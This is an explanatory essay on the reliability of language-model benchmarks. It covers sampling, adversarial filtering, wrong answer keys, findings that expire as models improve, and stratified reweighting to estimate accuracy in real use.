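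Changing the prompt format can also reorder model rankings, according to earlier evidence cited in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). Some of this instability may come from rigid scoring, since Hua and colleagues found much more consistent rankings when they used a language model to judge answers instead.

Hardt's other concern is that the weaker of two models may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". Nobody outside a company knows how much of a model's training data resembled the test. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This makes their preparation more equal, but the comparison then measures the fine-tuned models rather than the ones people use.

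### Is the best model good enough?

Even a perfectly stable ranking is enough for only some uses of a benchmark. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one may need only to know how the models rank, but a hospital that requires 90% accuracy also needs to know how accurate each model is. In the straight-line example above, two of the three models meet that requirement on the benchmark, but none meets it on the new data.

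To estimate a model's level of accuracy, the hospital needs a random sample of its own cases, and most benchmarks aren't random samples of anyone's cases. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling, and only 7.0% used it alone. Readily available data supplied all the questions for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the questions for another 27.0%. At least some questions were chosen deliberately to cover a planned range in 55.2% of the benchmarks.

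People often treat a benchmark average as though it came from a random sample of real use. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that the distribution that matters depends on the use case. They also found that models' results on different prompts are correlated, partly because some prompts have similar meanings and partly because models share weaknesses. Accounting for these correlations changed model rankings on major benchmarks.

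For some abilities, such as language understanding, nobody could draw a random sample of tasks even in principle, because no complete list of the tasks exists. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the world. Any test of such an ability is a selection, so the practical choice is often between a deliberate selection and an accidental one, neither of which has the advantages of random sampling.

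### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Many designers now choose hard examples because older tests have become too easy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. That is about 13 errors on its 10,000 test images, too few to rank good models. In adversarial filtering, designers run a model, called the adversary, on a pool of questions and discard most of those it answers correctly.

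Keeping only the questions that one model, the adversary, failed puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the questions in a pool, and 6% of the questions defeat both. If designers keep only the questions that the first model failed, it scores 0% on them and the second scores 40%, although the models are equally accurate on the pool. A third model, derived from the first, might score only 10%. If the designers had used the second model as the adversary, the first would have scored 40% and the second 0%.

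Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argue in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores without measuring the abilities researchers care about. Filtering tends to remove examples of skills that the model used as the adversary already handles well, so a later model could get worse at those skills without its score falling. They recommend better questions, more reliable labels and larger tests.

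Phang, Chen, Huang and Bowman tested this concern in 2021 by filtering evaluation data with 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, but the model rankings were often unstable and depended heavily on which adversary was used. In smaller experiments, questions that people had written to fool a model also affected that model disproportionately.

Kiela and colleagues defend a version of the method in *Dynabench* (2021). On their platform, people write questions that fool a current model, and the designers can replace that model as better ones appear. Kiela and colleagues concede that no such test can allow for models that don't exist yet, but suggest that using several different architectures would reduce the bias. Their approach keeps a test difficult and finds failures a fixed test would miss, but it doesn't estimate how often those failures occur.

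### Ambiguous questions and wrong labels

Filtering for questions that a model fails also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in a pool, and the model answers those questions correctly but gets no credit. If it gets 95% of the other questions right, it appears to fail 4.9% of the pool through its own errors and another 2% through errors in the key. Questions with a wrong key then make up 29% of the filtered test. Filtering with a better model that gets 99% of the other questions right raises that share to 67%, so the better model's apparent failures reveal less about models.

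The 2% figure may be optimistic, since 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering disproportionately selected questions on which human annotators disagreed.

On ImageNet, a strong model can be more accurate than the labels used to grade it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the original labels with new human judgments. Early models were considerably worse than the original labels at predicting what people preferred, but recent models had become better. A collection of such a model's "failures" would therefore include many photographs for which people prefer the model's answer to the original label.

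Random samples also contain wrong labels, but filtering hasn't increased their share. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that accuracy often underestimates models, because a photograph can show several objects and the benchmark accepts only one label. The errors of more accurate models tended to be more human-like, so the score was still informative. At high accuracy, however, it was hard to tell whether a gain came from better recognition or a closer fit to the benchmark's quirks.

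### The designer's mix and the developer's practice

Even when the questions are sound, the average score on a stress test depends on the mix of cases its designer chose. Half of the pairs in HANS are conflict cases, so a model that always follows the word-overlap rule scores 50%. If 90% of the pairs were conflict cases, the same model would score 10%. Neither score measures how often a user would see the model fail. Separate scores for the two kinds of pairs are more informative, because they show that the model scores 100% where the rule works and 0% where it doesn't.

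Developers can also train a model on a stress test's format. Many stress tests use templates, which a model can learn without learning the general ability. Brown and colleagues' video model gained 20 points on VSI-Bench from training on practice questions in the benchmark's style. Bean and colleagues warn that models can become fitted to a benchmark without any cheating, because researchers who compete on a popular benchmark tend to keep the techniques that suit it.

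Deliberately training on a stress test can help diagnose why a model fails it, though. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith trained models on a few examples from a stress test, then scored them on both the stress test and the original benchmark. If a few hundred examples fix the failure without lowering the benchmark score, the original training data probably lacked such cases. If the failure remains, the model may be unable to learn the task. A drop in the benchmark score suggests that the two tests conflict, perhaps because their designers labelled similar cases differently.

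### Underclaiming and findings that expire

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman warns against describing failures in ways that make models look less capable than they are. Researchers do this, for example, when they cite an old model's failure as if it applied to current systems, or treat accuracy on questions chosen for their difficulty as a measure of overall ability. Bowman worries that such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for the effects of more capable systems.

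Raji and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, using a high score to support claims far broader than the test can justify. Naming the model, the date and the source of the questions when reporting a result guards against both mistakes, because readers can see how far the result extends.

Old failures have proved a poor guide to new models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared its size in September 2026 with its size in the original paper, counting a finding as expired if at most a fifth of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened.

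An effect can expire without disappearing, because the threshold is a fifth of its original size. In 2023, for example, 55% of the citations that ChatGPT produced in one study were fake, so the threshold would be 11%. Recent models did better than that and rarely invented citations, though some still do.

Several of the findings are related to shortcuts, unstable answers or confidence:

| Finding | Related failure | Verdict |
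|---|---|---|
| Models do poorly at arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases | Relying on a familiar procedure | Expired |
| Models miss facts in the middle of a long text | Sensitivity to position | Expired |
| Models abandon correct answers when challenged | Unstable answers | Expired |
| Models that learn "A is B" fail to infer "B is A" (the reversal curse) | Sensitivity to how a fact is expressed | Weakened |
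| Judge models prefer longer answers | Relying on a superficial cue | Weakened |
| Models choose "random" numbers unevenly | Miscalibration in the broad sense of Hu and colleagues | Strengthened |

These results involve related effects but don't directly test paraphrasing or stated confidence, so they don't show that wording sensitivity or overconfidence has disappeared. Claude Opus 5.5's 29-point drop on families of similar questions in Humanity's First Exam suggests that inconsistency persists.

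Selection may also explain some of the decline. A failure becomes widely cited partly because it was striking in the first models tested, and a striking result tends to shrink on a second test even if the models have not improved. A steady decline from older to newer models is therefore better evidence of progress than an effect smaller than the one in the original paper.

Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* that the failures lasted an average of about 16 months after publication, but this varied widely. Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic within six weeks of the original report, while a racial stereotype lasted more than three years.

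Academic publishing makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the publication testing it appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the publications tested models at least a year old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper that reported students outperforming generative AI on certain exam questions. All of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

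Benchmark accuracy also goes out of date, but readers expect new scores with each release. A named weakness, such as miscounting letters, is easier to remember as a permanent fact about language models. It also gives developers something specific to fix.

### Combining the two designs

A tester can use written cases to measure each kind of failure and a random sample to find out how common each kind of input is. Divide the inputs into groups, called strata, such as ordinary cases and conflict cases. If stratum i makes up a share wᵢ of real use, and the model's accuracy on nᵢ test questions from it is uᵢ, then

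estimated accuracy in use = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ

standard error = √( Σᵢ wᵢ² uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) / nᵢ )

Suppose conflict cases make up 1% of real use, and a model is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of conflict cases. Its accuracy in use is 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 40%, or 89.5%. The tester can afford 1,000 questions and could either draw them all at random or use 700 ordinary cases and 300 conflict cases:

| | 1,000 random questions | 700 ordinary and 300 conflict cases |
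|---|---|---|
| Conflict cases in the test | About 10 | 300 |
| Margin of error on conflict cases | 30 points | 5.5 points |
| Margin of error on accuracy in use | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |

The second design measures the weakness far more precisely and loses very little precision on the overall figure. These margins use the standard formula. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* notes that this formula can be misleading when a test has only a few hundred questions, so testers should use exact or resampling methods for small strata.

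The share of each kind of input comes from a random sample that nobody has to answer or score. If 10 of 1,000 logged inputs are conflict cases, the estimated share is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. That uncertainty changes the estimate of overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. The tester can also reuse the same test results for other users without running the model again. If 20% of a user's inputs are conflict cases, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

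Reweighting corrects the mix of strata but not the choice of cases within them. If the conflict cases the tester wrote are harder than those users meet, the accuracy estimate will be too low. The tester can check this by scoring the few conflict cases in the random sample, although ten cases would reveal only a large difference.

Adversarially filtered questions are harder to reweight because the questions that the adversary answered correctly are missing. Designers can solve part of this problem by publishing the results from before filtering. If a model fails 500 of 10,000 candidate questions and the designers keep only those 500, the model scores 0% on the finished test but 95% on the candidates. Readers need the second number to judge how rare the failures are.

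Often nobody knows how common a stratum is, for instance because a product has no users yet. The tester should then report the random-sample accuracy and the stress-test results side by side, without averaging them. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend combining random or stratified sampling with questions that test known weaknesses. For GSM8K, they suggest adding reworded versions of the problems. If the tester scores the original problems separately, that accuracy remains comparable with earlier results, and the reworded versions show how many answers change with the wording.
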